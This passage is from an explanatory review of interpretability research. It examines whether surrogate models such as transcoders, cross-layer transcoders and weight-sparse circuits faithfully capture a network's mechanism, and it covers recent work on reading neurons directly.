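They first tried it on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

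The next test used language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, researchers can study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

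This would make the small model a surrogate with some evidence of a shared mechanism. However, the method depends on knowing which components lie outside each circuit, and that knowledge came from earlier intervention studies. If those studies missed an important component, changing it would alter the mechanism and make the variants invalid. Sun and Toneva also cannot yet explain why some of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models.

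## Controlled experiments on surrogates that score well and mislead

A surrogate of a large language model can pass fidelity and intervention tests and still describe the wrong mechanism. Usually nobody knows the right one, so some researchers work with small networks whose behaviour or mechanism they already know. They fit a surrogate with a standard method and compare it with the known answer.

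### Simplified attention on nested brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained their bracket networks, which had one attention head per layer, to predict which bracket closes the most recent open one. The training data was 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The scores count only closing brackets at least 10 positions after the brackets they close.

Each test set had 20,000 strings. One set reused arrangements from the training strings but changed the bracket types, so "([])" might become "{()}". Two sets had new arrangements, one limited to 32 brackets and the other longer, so that length alone could not explain a difference. A final set had deeper nesting than any training string. The networks were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate at the new depths.

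Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer, whose attention head looks for the most recent unmatched bracket. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets. They tried three simplifications and left the rest of the network alone:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the keys and queries of 1,000 training strings vary most. The surrogate keeps only the first few directions.
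- Clustering sorts the keys and the queries into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention puts all the attention on the best-matching key. Unlike the other two, it uses no data.

With only four directions, the surrogate made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the surrogate's predictions differed considerably from it. The same happened with clustering. A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that four directions capture what the head does, and would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

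The surrogate seems to lose the exact depth. One of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which is enough to tell the levels apart in a string nested two deep, but with three levels it doesn't separate depth 1 from depth 3. When the original network made a mistake, its attention often went to a bracket two levels too high or too low. A surrogate with eight directions reproduced this kind of mistake at shallow depths, but it also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

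One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It was faithful on every set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. On deep strings, the original often gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads some over the others. Suppose the right bracket is round and gets 40% of the attention, while several square ones share the other 60%. The original may then close with a square bracket, but the one-hot surrogate puts all its attention on the round one and gets the answer right. The surrogate would therefore lead people to expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

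Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, since clusters made from strings of depth 10 include none for depth 15. But Friedman and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little of the variation in the keys and queries. The decomposition then discards that feature, whatever data it is fitted to. A score such as variance explained misses the feature for the same reason.

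### The same test on computer code

They repeated the experiment on networks with four layers and 16 attention heads, trained to predict the next character of Java functions. They tested these networks on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, and on Java functions with deeper nesting. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, by a statistically significant margin. Deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, unlike in random strings of brackets, the context often shows which bracket comes next, so the network does not depend on one head to track it.

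The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one attention head to 16 directions cut agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. A low-dimensional simplification of the head therefore understates how well its copying generalizes to new languages.

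These agreement figures include only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they measure how often the surrogate was also right. They do not show whether it reproduces the original's mistakes, as a faithful surrogate must. Simplifying a whole circuit might also cause larger gaps than simplifying a single head.

### A feature that the original does not have

In the bracket experiments, the surrogates' outputs on new inputs showed that they were unfaithful. Olah instead looks for a wrong mechanism inside a transcoder. The original network is the many-input version of the running example, with the neurons ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each input. When trained on data where most inputs are zero at any one time, a transcoder finds almost exactly these neurons.

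Olah then made one data point p appear in about 5% of the training examples. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The original treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a new feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

which recognises p and outputs all of p at once. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the original had memorised this example, which it had not.

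The sparsity penalty causes this because it increases with each active feature during training. The original's mechanism uses three active features on p, one for each 1, while the memorised feature is the only one active when it replaces them. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the memorised feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p and 0 whenever only one or two of these inputs are active. If p makes up a fraction q of the data and each active feature adds s to the penalty, memorising p reduces the average penalty per example by 2qs.

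To get this saving, the transcoder also has to keep the three ordinary features at zero on p. One way is to replace ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), which is 0 at p. But if x₂ is −0.6 and the other inputs are zero, this feature wrongly outputs 0.3. The shortcut therefore helps only if the saving outweighs such errors. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and the sparsity penalty, rather than either alone, determines whether the memorised feature appears.

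### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A network's Jacobian at an input is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on each output. At p, the original and the transcoder give the same outputs but have different Jacobians. For the first three inputs and outputs, using the memorised feature with λ = 1, they are:

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Effect of x₃ |
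|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2, original | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3, original | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each output, transcoder | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising x₁ by 0.01 changes one output of the original but all three outputs of the transcoder. Jacobian matching penalises this difference by adding the sum of its squared entries to the training loss:

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖².

Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take a huge amount of computation. Training can instead multiply both Jacobians by a random vector v and compare the results, which takes little. If every entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference still averages 6.

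With this penalty, the memorised feature disappeared from the toy model, but the ordinary features for the first three inputs stayed slightly distorted. Jacobian matching also addresses the earlier problem that bounding the difference between two networks' outputs does not bound the difference between their slopes. However, it applies only at the training examples and is a penalty rather than a proved bound.

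Training can also exploit a sparsity penalty that depends on the size of activations, by using features that adjust the transcoder's slopes but barely increase the penalty. For example, the feature ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. Olah found that a penalty closer to a plain count of active features helps a lot.

In a real model, a perfect match may not be desirable. Suppose the model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things. When the concept is active, the Jacobian should have one strong pattern for it and nine weak ones for the other things. Olah regards the weak patterns as a by-product of sharing neurons, so a transcoder that reproduced them would be harder to read without being more informative.

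Matching slopes also cannot distinguish the earlier networks f and h. Both compute |x| between −1 and 1, and networks with equal outputs throughout a region have equal slopes inside it. Olah favors the Jacobian because, in a single ReLU layer, it combines the input and output weights of the active neurons and ignores irrelevant choices, such as doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. But the second neuron of h, ReLU(1 − x), is active at every x below 1, so it never switches on or off inside the domain, and its slope just adds to that of the first neuron. Olah presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

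### A surrogate that skips a step

In the cross-layer transcoders used for circuit tracing, a feature that reads from one layer can write to all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests what they do with this freedom on a network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

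ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of the first two neurons is 1, and if c and d differ, one of the last two is 1. The second layer has a single neuron that adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Its output is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every case perfectly. The ordinary transcoder learned a second-layer feature that uses the first layer's results. The cross-layer transcoder instead learned a lookup table, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features detect the four inputs for which the answer is true and write the final answer directly, and the other four detect pairs that do not differ.

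Switching off the second-layer neuron in the original network destroys the answer, but the surrogate's circuit does not include this step. A score based on outputs cannot reveal the difference because the test already covers all sixteen possible inputs.

The incentive comes from how training measures complexity. When the answer is true, a two-step mechanism needs at least one active feature in each layer. A single first-layer feature can replace both if it also writes to the second layer, and this extra output doesn't increase a penalty that counts only active features.

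Some cross-layer transcoders also penalize the size of a feature's outputs, but the usual formula treats the outputs to all layers as one long vector. The penalty for one feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers is then √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4. This difference grows with the number of layers.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

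Nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2 or Gemma 2, so the study looks for the pattern the incentive predicts, which is too much computation in the early layers. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The ordinary transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

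For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the researchers used existing transcoders to trace the most likely next token on a few dozen prompts. The features' total contribution grew steadily from layer to layer with ordinary transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

Both results fit the theory, but a faithful cross-layer transcoder would also lean towards early layers, because it is designed to represent a concept that several layers build up together only once, where it first appears. Counting features therefore cannot distinguish a justified merger from a skipped step. The study recommends cutting the connection between the two layers in the original network. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same concept, and fail if the second layer transforms what the first one computed.

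Gemma 2 predicts "sell" with near certainty at the end of the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the ordinary transcoders' circuit, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs, so general grammar supports the memorised phrase. In the cross-layer circuit, the important features connect mostly to early features that respond to particular tokens or are always active, which suggests pure memorisation.

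The researchers tested the verb features on new text and found them active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts with lists of verbs and in none of 20 controls. Pushing the features' activations below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 contains general information about verb forms that the cross-layer circuit leaves out. It does not prove that the ordinary transcoders are right about the rest of the mechanism, and the researchers concede that the model may use a lookup table for the real licence.

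### Whether a skipped step matters

When the researchers published an early version, one critic objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The critic suggested testing the XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the two mechanisms might produce different outputs. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input, so faithfulness requires more than good predictions.

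The XOR network bears out the reply. Consider a one-step surrogate for the final answer, written by hand for illustration, that adds four features of the form

ReLU( ±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3 ),

one for each combination of signs. It gives the right answer on all 16 inputs. It also equals the original when the inputs take any values between −1 and 1. If a − b and c − d are both at least 1 in size, both networks give the sum of the two sizes minus 3, or 0 if that is negative. If either is smaller than 1, both give 0. Testing every point of this domain would therefore reveal nothing.

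The original and the surrogate still differ under intervention. When a differs from b and c differs from d, switching off the first-layer neuron that detected the difference between a and b changes the original's answer from 1 to 0. The one-step surrogate cannot predict this drop because it has no such intermediate result. The two also differ outside the domain. At a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original gives 1 and the surrogate gives 0.

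The critic is therefore right if the goal is only to predict answers on a domain where the circuit has been shown to agree with the model. But people often use circuits to find out whether a model computed an answer or retrieved it, or which part of the model to change. For those purposes, a missing step makes the circuit wrong even if every prediction is correct.

The study proposes either penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the reduced penalty for writing to several layers, or letting features write only to the next few layers. The researchers have not tested either change systematically. Someone who tried a version of the first on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

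### How far toy results reach

An experiment on a toy model can prove that a standard method can produce a false account, but not how often this happens in a large model. According to the XOR study, its own result may depend on having only 16 inputs, because a lookup table becomes impractical with many more.

Larger transcoders might make this shortcut easier to learn, although the layer must also hold all the other features. With n pairs, the XOR task would require 2n neurons in the first layer and one in the second, while the one-step lookup table would need 2ⁿ features. For 10 pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features. But a layer with 10,000 features has room for the 8,192 entries that 13 pairs require, and the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist.

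The conditions in Olah's experiment are also common in practice. Transcoders for language models train with sparsity penalties on text that contains many repeated passages, such as licences. But real language models also memorise some of these passages, so a transcoder feature that recognises one may be faithful. The toy experiment is a reason to test such features in the original model rather than reject them.

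The bracket results have the most direct support outside a toy setting, because Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap on real code. But their networks were still small, and the gap varied across kinds of prediction. None of these experiments provides an error rate that could be applied to a frontier model's surrogate.

### Training a network that needs no surrogate

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by making the original network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

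The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

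The best evidence that these accounts are right is a successful prediction. In the circuit that determines whether to close one bracket or two, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the circuit uses this average as the nesting depth. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. So the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model, not only in the circuit, and found that dense models of similar ability make the same mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error, as the circuit also predicts.

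However, each circuit is a surrogate for the sparse model it was cut from. Switching off the circuit badly damages performance on the task, which shows that its parts matter. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the rest of the model at its average activations is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results and then presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's own computations.

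Weights can be studied directly, without extracting a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The greater obstacle is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. The sparse model is then a surrogate again, but they can test it by intervention. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model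 became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These two examples in a four-layer model are promising but do not establish that the sparse and dense models share their mechanisms.

### Reading the original's own neurons

Researchers usually build replacement networks because single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Several groups challenged this reason in late 2026. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of mixed neurons and should study networks directly instead of training a second model to untangle them.

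Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models, and different criteria each account for part of the difference. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

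*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which each layer contains many small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The loss therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which would leave far fewer neurons to explain for each token.

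The saving looks smaller in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest has far more neurons. Tigges and colleagues had also left one expert untouched in the original experiment because it is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept in that experiment was about 18% instead of 7.8%.

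Even 286,000 readable neurons are too many for a person to follow, but a single behaviour may depend on far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, then built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This avoids the reconstruction error of a replacement network and any features that are artifacts of its training. The resulting circuit still leaves out most of the model, so it needs the same tests as any other circuit.

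Others study a neuron's output rather than what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

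Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent related concepts. An explanation that names a single neuron for a fact would therefore be incomplete even if it described that neuron perfectly.

An incomplete account is enough for some purposes. A detector's performance, for example, can be checked directly even if nobody understands its whole mechanism. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such applications. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models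 down into interpretable components and now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

Reading neurons directly still involves a surrogate, because the description of a neuron is a simpler model of it. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by having another language model use them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, since a neuron for the Titanic is unlikely to respond to a random passage, and it does not show whether the description could distinguish the Titanic from other ships.

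testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks how far the neuron findings serve one of the original aims of interpretability, which was to anticipate what a model will do in new situations. Friedman and colleagues' simplified attention heads failed in exactly such situations. Tigges and colleagues have one result that bears on this. Using only the descriptions, a model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Their descriptions can therefore predict strong activations beyond the text they had collected, but this test does not look for unfamiliar inputs that activate a neuron for reasons its description leaves out.
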